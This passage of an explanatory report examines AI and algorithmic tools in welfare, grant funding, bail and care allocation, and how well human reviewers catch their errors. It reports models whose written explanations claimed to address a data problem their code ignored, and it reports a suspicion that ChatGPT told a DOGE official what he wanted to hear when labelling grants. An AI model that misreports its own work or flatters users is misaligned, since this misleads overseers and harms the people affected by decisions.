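Suppose 100 very frail people live in the council's area, and half of them would have a serious fall within a year without home care. Care reduces the risk to 10 per cent. The council gave care to 80 of them, and 8 fell. Of the 20 who received no care, 10 fell. The records therefore contain 18 falls among the 100 very frail people. Of another 100 people who were less frail and received no care, 25 fell. A tool trained on these records will rank the less frail group as higher risk, and the council could withdraw care from the people it was protecting.

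One remedy is to train the tool only on people who received no care. In the very frail group, 10 of those 20 people fell, which gives the correct risk of 50 per cent. This works if people with the same recorded characteristics had the same underlying risk whether or not they received care. If assessors chose the frailest people for reasons they didn't write down, the 20 who received no care were healthier than the 80 who did, and the tool will still underestimate the risk.

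Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would detect the problem. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write a program that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare or employment. Each model got a description of the task, an explanation of the data and ten example rows. The instructions came in seven versions, ranging from no hint to a full account of the target and method. An AI judge scored the answers, and one of the researchers checked its labels by hand.

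| Programs that dealt with the problem, given no hint | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the instructions stated the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99 to 100 per cent of the programs were right. Describing how the decisions affected the outcomes was nearly always enough for the newer models. So the models could write the correct program, but they rarely recognised without help that the health and child-welfare tasks required it.

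The written explanations were an unreliable guide to what the programs did. In 57 per cent of the newer models' child-welfare answers without a hint, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the program did not deal with it. A manager who read only the explanation might well think the model had dealt with it.

A human analyst might not catch the mistake. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which Herdağdelen and colleagues randomly assigned AI agents preferences about choices such as which outcome to measure. Expert analysts followed the agents' preferences in 86 per cent of these choices.

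Zhang and Coston didn't test whether a model would use cost in place of need. They chose decision dependency partly because it has a definite fix they could look for in the program, whereas a bad stand-in for need may have none. Their results are a good reason for an office to write down its target before asking a model for help, and to have someone check the program against that target.

### Better prediction or more capacity

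A council that has displaced 150 people can pay for a better tool or for more places. The "prediction-access ratio" compares these two options. It comes from Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023). *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts it to programmes that try to reach the people in greatest need.

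Let *V* be the share of the worst-off people whom the programme reaches, which is 350 ÷ 500 = 0.70 for the council. The ratio is

(gain in *V* from more capacity) ÷ (gain in *V* from better prediction).

Suppose that 100 more places would reach another 40 of the 500 people most in need, and a better tool would reach another 20 with the existing places. As shares of the 500, the gains are 0.08 and 0.04, a ratio of 2, so the council should add the places if they cost less than twice as much as the tool. If the places cost £1 million a year, the council should buy the tool if it costs £200,000 and add the places if the tool costs £800,000.

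Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues applied the idea to records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long each would be out of work, then tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. About 15 per cent of cases lasted more than a year, which is Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. The model explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of attempts to predict people's lives.

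About 1,500 of every 10,000 jobseekers would be unemployed for more than a year. If the employment service could screen only some of the 10,000 to see who needed support, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed people reached | Extra people reached per 100 extra screenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 (28%) | 42 |
| 2,500 | 840 (56%) | 28 |
| 4,000 | 1,125 (75%) | 19 |

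The service is looking for 1,500 people, and screening at random would reach 15 of them per 100 screenings. The model is useful because it does better than that, especially in the first 1,000 screenings, but the service still has to screen far more than 1,500 people to reach most of the 1,500.

The researchers then compared screening another 10 per cent of jobseekers with explaining another 10 percentage points of the variation. With a model like this one, extra screening generally reached more people, and its advantage was greatest when the service could screen very few. In theory, a small improvement in prediction helps more than extra screening when the tool explains almost nothing, because any information is then much better than guessing. The same is true when the tool is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

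They also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. It reached 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the worst-off people than the full model, and the service could make up the difference with some extra screening. That is a useful comparison to ask for when a supplier offers an expensive model.

A ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that capacity is the better investment, because it compares one percentage point of capacity with one percentage point of explained variation, and these can have very different costs. The researchers leave costs out of the ratio so that each organisation can use its own. They also measured whether the programme would find people, but did not measure whether its support would help them get a job.

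Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that wrongly selecting someone does no harm. That is reasonable when selection means an interview at the job centre, as in the German case, but not when it means one of 500 home care places. The council could still use their idea at an earlier, cheaper stage, with the tool choosing 800 people for a home visit and the assessors choosing 500 of those for places. If the 800 included 440 of the 500 people most in need and the assessors judged correctly, the number displaced would fall from 150 to 60. The council would have to pay for 800 visits, but it would not need more places or a better tool.

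The same research suggests that the council's hypothetical tool is unusually good. In the researchers' simple model, where needs and prediction errors follow bell curves, a tool that reaches 350 of the 500 must have scores that correlate with true need at about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The German model's correlation was about 0.39, and with that correlation the council's tool would reach only about 210 people and displace 290. The bell-curve model is only a rough guide. For the German service with 2,500 screenings, it gives 47 per cent, but the actual figure was 56 per cent.

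### Scoring grant applications

Research funding has no agreed measure of need or merit, so researchers have to compare a tool's scores with the opinions of experts who often disagree. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,267 applications to two British research councils in 2023. They ran six language models inside the funder's secure system, which ruled out the largest commercial models. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged ten Gemma scores for each application, using slightly different instructions each time.

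Gemma's scores were higher and closer together than the reviewers' scores. In one funding round, reviewers averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The researchers therefore compared rankings instead of scores. Gemma's ranking had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with those of the panel members who judge the shortlisted applications.

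Those figures are easier to interpret as displacement, so the last column below uses the bell-curve model to estimate how much two rankings of the applications would overlap in their top quarter.

| Rankings compared | Average correlation | Shared share of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 | 36% |
| Gemma and one reviewer | 0.19 | 33% |
| Two panel members | 0.38 | 43% |
| Gemma and one panel member | 0.14 | 31% |
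| Two random rankings | 0 | 25% |

Gemma was only slightly worse than a reviewer at predicting what another reviewer would think. The small gap reflects reviewers' disagreement as much as Gemma's ability, since two reviewers would disagree on nearly two-thirds of the top quarter. Panel members agree with each other more, partly because they have all seen the reviewers' scores, and Gemma was much further behind them.

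The comparison put Gemma at some disadvantage because it was given only two sections of each application. Newer or larger models might also do better. But high agreement with reviewers would not prove that a model picks the best research, because it might only reproduce their preferences.

Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the models are too weak to replace the final panel, but might replace one reviewer or help to identify the weakest applications for quick rejection. The second use needs care because, under the bell-curve model, a funder that automatically rejected the quarter that Gemma ranked lowest would reject about 15 per cent of the reviewers' top quarter, or roughly 80 of the 2,267 applications. The Spanish funder La Caixa, which uses language models to find applications that are unlikely to succeed, has people check them before rejection. An evaluator could count how many strong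 applications those people keep from being rejected.

### Choosing between equal candidates

Bunched scores are also a problem because they create ties. If 80 applicants have the same score and only 30 places remain, the way they are ordered determines which 30 get care.

*Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented service that sends nurses to patients' homes. For each of 24 tasks, a language model had to choose between a male and a female nurse with the same qualifications, experience and workload. The researchers collected 540 answers from three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The man was Candidate A in half the cases and the woman in the other half.

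In the 288 answers about technical procedures and patient education, the models chose Candidate A every time, although they had given the two nurses identical scores in 285 of them. Men received exactly half the work because the researchers had alternated whether the man or the woman was Candidate A. An audit that compared only the success rates of men and women would have found no disparity, even though the models' choices did not depend on who the nurses were.

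It isn't clear why the models preferred Candidate A. That nurse came first in the description, the models had to score her or him first, and the sample answer in the instructions was "A". The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and forced them to choose. The result may depend on these instructions, but a real service could easily have similar ones. If it listed nurses by the date they joined, the newest could lose every tie.

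An office can easily test whether the order of the candidates affects a tool's choice by reversing the order and running the tool again. If the choice changes, the tool hasn't found a real difference between the candidates, and a lottery would be fairer. Thelwall and colleagues note that some research funders already draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold.

For six intimate tasks, such as replacing a urinary catheter, the researchers also changed the patient's gender. Changing it from female to male led the models to switch from a female to a male nurse 57 times, and never the reverse. These switches are harder to call errors because many patients would prefer a nurse of their own gender for such care, but the models had no information about what these patients wanted. A service could ask patients what they prefer and check whether its tool follows their answers.

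### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Scholars' and authors' organisations sued, along with several people who had lost their funding. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the grants were cancelled.

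President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each grant's connection with those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

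Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and include an explanation, all in less than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

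ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, saying it would help people understand Roman history and law. It also answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a whaling exhibition whose description included the word "inclusive". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer Fox wanted. Nobody had tested this, though Fox could have done so by asking the opposite question about the same projects and checking whether the answers were consistent.

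Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists, which marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a "DEI Rationale". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden. Fox sent the cancellation notices under the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman.

McDonald didn't know that the rationales came from ChatGPT, but he noticed that some made no sense. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, and acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McMahon found no evidence that either of them had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

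The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and cut spending, and that McDonald had made the final decision. It attributed any viewpoint discrimination to ChatGPT, arguing that Fox had used it only to bring out relevant context and inform the rationales. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected these arguments on 7 May 2026. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the two could not be treated as separate. She ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but not to pay the grants immediately. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned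 Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

ChatGPT had only labelled descriptions, which would have been harmless in a library catalogue. But Fox put the labels in a list that determined who kept their money, so a project marked "Yes" lost its grant unless someone stepped in. The wording of the question made this worse. Staff had recorded how strongly each project was connected with DEI, but the words "at all" meant that a passing mention counted as much as a project's main subject.

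It is much harder to say how many cancellations ChatGPT caused. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as related to DEI, but the final lists also drew on the staff ratings. DOGE also cancelled several hundred grants without that mark because they dated from the Biden years. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore gave little protection, and DOGE might have cancelled many of the "Yes" grants without using ChatGPT. To measure ChatGPT's influence, we would have to know which grants DOGE would have cancelled using the staff ratings alone. McMahon didn't need to answer that, because the cancellations were unlawful either way.

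More accurate labels wouldn't have made the cancellations lawful. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that had traditionally been underrepresented. A tool that identified DEI perfectly would have flagged many of the grants closest to the agency's legal purpose. Checking ChatGPT's answers against a written definition of DEI would have caught the errors on the Roman laws and the whaling exhibition, but it would not have shown that DOGE was sorting the grants by the wrong criterion.

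## What human review catches and misses

Most organisations that use AI in decisions rely on a person to catch its mistakes, and several laws on automated decisions depend on how involved that person is. When a caseworker acts on a tool's output, the resulting decision can be better or worse than one that either would have made alone, so the organisation has to test these joint decisions directly.

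### Checking a draft and checking a recommendation

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office approves a claim, but the tool drafts a letter telling the applicant it was refused. The caseworker decided the case, so they can spot the error by reading the letter. A wrong appeal deadline is easier to miss, but they can check it in a minute.

Suppose the tool recommends "Refuse, income above the limit" before anyone has decided the case. To check this, the caseworker has to open the file, add up the payslips, look for recent changes and apply the rule, which is the same work as deciding the case without the tool. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. Offices usually adopt a tool because they think it predicts better than their staff, but they rely on the same staff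 to find its mistakes.

This limits how much time a tool can save if caseworkers check it properly. Suppose a case takes 50 minutes without the tool. As in the earlier example, accepting a recommendation saves 20 minutes and investigating it costs 30 minutes extra, here whether or not the caseworker ends up agreeing. If the office investigates *n* of its 10,000 cases, its net saving in minutes is

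20 × (10,000 − *n*) − 30 × *n*,

which reaches zero when *n* is 4,000. If caseworkers chose cases at random, they would find at most 40 per cent of the tool's errors before it stopped saving time. To find more, they have to be good at guessing which recommendations are wrong.

### From 400 errors to 390

The supplier's tool makes 500 wrong recommendations in 10,000. Suppose caseworkers catch 60 per cent of them, which leaves 200. They also overrule some correct recommendations. If they do this in 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct ones, they add 190 errors, and the total is

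500 × 0.40 + 9,500 × 0.02 = 200 + 190 = 390

wrong decisions, compared with 400 without the tool.

Caseworkers have caught 60 per cent of the tool's errors, but the office makes only ten fewer wrong decisions a year. Caseworkers also mistakenly override 2 per cent of correct recommendations, and because these outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the mistaken overrides offset much of the benefit. If caseworkers caught only 58 per cent of the errors, the improvement would disappear. To meet the office's standard of 350 wrong decisions, they would have to catch 68 per cent.

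If all 190 mistaken overrides turned correct approvals into refusals, the office would have created 190 wrongful denials by reviewing the tool's work.

Mistaken overrides matter more as a tool improves. Suppose a new version makes only 100 wrong recommendations in 10,000, and caseworkers still catch 60 per cent of the errors and overrule 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. They would miss 40 errors and wrongly overrule 198 correct recommendations, making 238 wrong decisions in total. That is far fewer than 400, but more than twice as many as the tool would make alone. Caseworkers might overrule the tool less as they came to trust it, but then they would probably miss more of its errors.

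### The same override rate, from 10 errors to 990

The override rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that caseworkers reject. In the example it is 490 in 10,000, or 4.9 per cent. The same rate is compatible with very different results:

| Wrong recommendations overruled | Correct recommendations overruled | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 0 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 300 | 190 | 4.9% | 390 |
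| 25 | 465 | 4.9% | 940 |
| 0 | 490 | 4.9% | 990 |

The third row shows roughly what would happen if caseworkers overruled recommendations at random. A manager who saw only the 4.9 per cent couldn't tell whether the staff were excellent or careless, and a rate close to zero would be just as ambiguous.

Green reports that, under European and British data protection guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. The concern is reasonable, but if an office set its caseworkers a target for overrides, they could meet it by making more mistakes.

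### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper expresses every difference in standard deviations, so that tasks scored in different ways can be compared. A positive figure means that people and AI did better together.

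| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

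On average, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. The improvement over people working without AI may be overstated, because experiments in which AI helped people appear more likely to have been published.

One research team used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation, based on the arithmetic of the benefits office, is that people who overrule a very accurate tool will usually be overruling correct advice.

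The results for decisions and for creating content are consistent with the difference between checking a recommendation and checking a draft. But only 34 of the 370 results concerned creating content, and the researchers offer another explanation, which is that creating content includes routine parts that AI can do well.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence in it, made no significant difference on average. A benefits office therefore shouldn't assume that its caseworkers will find more errors if the tool explains its answers.

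The right comparison depends on what the office is allowed to do. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant question is whether caseworkers do better with the tool than without it. These averages don't show that for a particular office, because results varied widely between experiments and the participants included doctors, students and people hired online.

### Judges with and without a risk score

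*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either sets cash bail or releases the arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

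The researchers calculated a recommendation in all 1,891 cases but randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw it. They could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with it | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
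| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 75 per cent of cases when shown it, an override rate of 24.5 per cent, and in about 70 per cent when not shown it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10, so the override rate alone could give an exaggerated impression of its influence. The recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the total use of cash bail hardly changed.

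Greater agreement would be an improvement only if the tool was right in those cases. The researchers faced the problem of selective labels. When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released on a signature bond, so unnecessary cash bail can't be observed.

The researchers couldn't count the cases of unnecessary cash bail, but they could work out whether the tool changed the number. Cases were randomly assigned to have the judge see the tool's recommendation or not, so about the same share of people in each group would behave well if released on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, in which case researchers can observe their good behaviour, or unnecessary cash bail, in which case they can't. If the judge gives signature bonds to three more of them per hundred cases after seeing the recommendation, three fewer must be getting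 unnecessary cash bail.

The benefits office could use the same method. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applications to caseworkers with the tool and 1,000 to caseworkers without it, then audits only the approvals. It finds 560 eligible people among those approved with the tool and 500 among those approved without it. Both groups of 1,000 should contain about the same number of eligible people, so the tool prevented roughly 60 wrongful denials. With groups of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 105 because of chance. The office can make this estimate without reviewing any denials, but it still would not know how many wrongful denials remain.

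In Dane County, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate for any of the three risks. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They could only calculate the best and worst results compatible with the data, because the tool would have given signature bonds to some people for whom the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Even in the best case, the tool would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a 2024 language model that they gave the same information about each person.

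Whether the judge is preferable to the tool depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't return. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

The analysis used interim data from about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, which also used the interim data and reached the same main conclusions. The analysis evaluates decisions only by how people would behave on a signature bond, whereas a real judge may consider other things. But the result is not unusual. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that these tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

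### Advice from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which may make its advice harder to resist than a numerical risk score. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants did worse with AI than without it. The consultants were better at the task than the AI, so the average in the meta-analysis would have suggested a gain. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that expert analysts usually followed AI agents' preferences, even though these were random. Neither experiment involved caseworkers deciding applications, and neither shows that fluent writing was the cause.

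Tests of the model alone, such as the clinical comparison by Chappidi and colleagues, don't measure what doctors do with the model's answers.

Reviewers also have trouble with mistakes that produce no output to check. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1 and a program that sorts text by topic to analyse case notes and track whether families were meeting agreed goals. The tools could signal progress, but they missed developments that took social-work judgement to recognise, and staff most wanted help with those.

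Moon and colleagues didn't test how caseworkers would act on these signals. If an agency reviewed only the families a tool had flagged, even perfect reviewers would not find the ones it had missed. The agency would also need someone to read a random sample of the unflagged files.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such policies can make matters worse. His argument has five steps:

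1. The policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most evidence suggests that overseers can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore fail to provide the protection they promise.
5. Officials and the public believe in the protection anyway, so they accept flawed algorithms and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

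There is evidence that people follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and trust an algorithm more when it explains itself, even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained people despite recommendations to release them.

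When a wrongful arrest in Detroit followed a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm for sorting jobseekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

People who want to improve human review are most likely to dispute the third step. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard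 deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse. When the AI also explained its answers, they did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

These differences are uncertain, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain them. Feedback is also hard to provide in a benefits office, which may not discover a wrongful denial for months, if ever. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. They also cite an argument by Hullman and others that many experiments didn't give participants enough information to identify the right answer. If so, we can learn little about the participants' judgement from their mistakes.

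Evidence from real agencies is also mixed. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Dane County, the judge was more lenient than the tool, unlike the judges in Green's examples.

These replies weaken the third step from "overseers can't do this" to "overseers often don't, under ordinary conditions". The weaker claim still supports his criticism of laws that require only that a person be involved, but it is a weaker objection to an office that has measured how many errors its caseworkers catch. The fifth step rests on individual cases, which show that officials sometimes use oversight as an excuse, but not how often they would otherwise have rejected the algorithm.

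He also argues that if a government shouldn't use a tool at all, for example because it violates people's rights, then even reviewers who corrected all the tool's errors would only make it look more acceptable.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency publish a justification for each algorithm, including evidence that its staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. The agency would run experiments first with ordinary people, then with the kind of staff it employs. So he and his critics agree that review needs testing. They differ mainly over what to assume until it is tested, and he would assume that it doesn't work. That is a sensible default given how little the benefits office gains from catching 60 per cent of errors, though it would delay some useful tools.

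### Testing the reviewers

Interviewing staff is a poor way to test human review. The asylum caseworkers who said that summaries had not influenced them may have been right, but nobody had checked. The benefits office could use four better tests, each of which uses some of the time the tool saves. If its caseworkers investigate 1,500 recommendations a year and overrule 490, the tool saves about 2,080 hours by the formula above.

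**Planted errors.** The office takes closed files whose correct outcome it has established, attaches wrong recommendations and mixes them with live cases. It blocks the resulting letters and payments. To estimate a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within five percentage points, it needs

1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 370

planted errors. At about an hour each, they take 370 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the work of preparing them. The alternative is to recheck accepted recommendations at random, but only about 2 per cent of those are wrong, so the office would have to recheck hundreds of files to find even a dozen missed errors.

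The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as mistaking two weeks' pay for one week's. If they are too obvious, the test will overstate how many real errors caseworkers catch. Planting too many at once may have the same effect by making caseworkers unusually alert. The test shouldn't be used to rank staff, because with 20 caseworkers, each would see only 18 or 19 planted errors, and the margin of error for one person's catch rate would be more than 20 percentage points either way.

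Even a test with 370 planted errors is too imprecise to show whether the office is better off with the tool. If caseworkers catch between 55 and 65 per cent of errors and mistaken overrides stay at 190, there will be between 365 and 415 wrong decisions. That range is too wide to confirm a reduction of ten, though the test can show that caseworkers catch far fewer errors than the office assumed. The office also has to count the mistaken overrides, which it can do by having a second caseworker decide all 490 overruled cases afresh. This takes about 410 hours.

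The computer system can record how long caseworkers spend on each case and which documents they open, at almost no cost. If someone accepts a refusal after 90 seconds without opening an eighty-page file, they have not reviewed it. A long time is much weaker evidence of a review, because the caseworker may have left the file open during lunch. If the office responded by requiring ten more minutes of reading in every case, it would lose about 1,670 hours, or four-fifths of the time it had saved.

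Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The office can try this in a random tenth of cases and record how often caseworkers change their minds, and whether they move towards the right answer or away from it. This would lose about a tenth of the time saved, or 210 hours.

If caseworkers did this in every case, the tool would save no time but could prevent many errors. If the caseworkers' 400 errors and the tool's 500 were independent, both would be wrong in only 20 cases, and they would disagree in 860. If a second caseworker settled those disagreements correctly nine times out of ten, the office would make 86 + 20 = 106 wrong decisions. These second reviews would take about 720 extra hours a year. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a confusing file can lead both to the wrong decision. If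 both were wrong in 200 cases, the total would be 250, still much lower than 390.

A caseworker may recognise that a recommendation is wrong but lack the authority to reject it. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities was in this position when the agency cancelled its grants. The office should check what happens after a caseworker overrides a recommendation, including how often managers reverse the override and whether it counts against the caseworker's targets.

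The office should also compare the effort needed to accept a recommendation with the effort needed to override it. Allegheny County requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides, a measure that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement could prevent mistaken overrides, but it could also discourage correct ones, since accepting a wrong recommendation requires no form. The office could plant the same errors with and without the requirement and compare how often caseworkers catch them. If the form and approval took 20 minutes per override, 490 overrides would add about 160 hours of work, not counting the effects of any errors that caseworkers let through to avoid the paperwork.

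Planting errors, rechecking overrides and having caseworkers decide first in a tenth of cases would together take about 990 hours, nearly half the time the tool saves in a year. An office with 100,000 cases could use samples of the same size, which would take about 5 per cent of the time the tool saves there.

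## Testing before and during live use

Planting errors in live work shows how well caseworkers catch a tool's mistakes, but by then the tool is already affecting applicants. The benefits office can find many faults sooner by testing the tool on past cases, then on live cases with the output hidden, and then in a small randomised trial. It can also monitor the tool for as long as it stays in use. Applicants bear more of the risk at each step, so the office should decide in advance which results would stop it from moving to the next step.

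### Four tests in order

The office first tests the tool on closed files that the developer hasn't seen, after experienced reviewers have established the correct outcome for each. This is the easiest way to find a misread rule or payslip. If a tenth of applicants are paid fortnightly and the tool gets half of them wrong, a random sample of 2,000 of last year's 10,000 files will contain about 200 of these applicants and about 100 of the errors. The office should not proceed if wrongful denials exceed its limit, overall or in any group large enough to measure. A good result doesn't show how caseworkers will use the tool or whether it will work on next year's applicants.

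The next step is a shadow test, in which the tool processes new applications but the caseworkers deciding them don't see its output. This can reveal faults that don't show up with tidy old files, such as trouble with blurred scans. It also shows how many people the tool would refuse, before any of them are affected. Reviewers then examine the applications on which the tool and the caseworkers disagree, and the office should correct any refusals that caseworkers got wrong. The office should stop here if the tool would wrongly refuse more people than caseworkers do, unless it has evidence that caseworkers will catch the extra errors. A shadow test can't provide that evidence, because nobody has relied on the tool yet.

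A randomised trial can show how the tool changes caseworkers' decisions. The office assigns a small random share of applications to caseworkers who see the tool's output, and compares their decisions with those on the other applications. It should end the trial if wrongful denials rise, and it shouldn't expand the tool's use unless total errors fall to the standard it set. If the same caseworkers handle both kinds of application, they may start reading every file less closely, which would hide some of the harm. Randomly assigning caseworkers instead of applications avoids this, but requires more caseworkers.

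To protect applicants during the trial, a second person can check refusals before the letters go out. The office has to count the refusals this person corrects. Otherwise it will have tested the tool only with this check in place, as the Home Office did with its asylum summariser, and may later remove the check.

A trial of a few months will probably miss rare errors, and it ends before caseworkers have fully got used to the tool. The office can find these errors, and any problems that come with familiarity, only by monitoring the tool after launch. If it keeps deciding a small random share of cases without the tool, it can still compare those decisions with the ones made using it.

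*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes that a tool go live only if it reaches a minimum score on every aspect of quality as well as on average, so good writing can't make up for missing facts. In each round of testing, the team records the model, its instructions, the scores and the reasons for each choice. Ending the process without a release is also a legitimate outcome under this proposal. The team sets its own minimums, so a lax team could still pass a poor tool, but others could see the numbers and object.

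### Smart Check's design and consultation

Amsterdam followed much of this sequence with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests on its own data for the journalists. The results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

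Normally, a caseworker reviews each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

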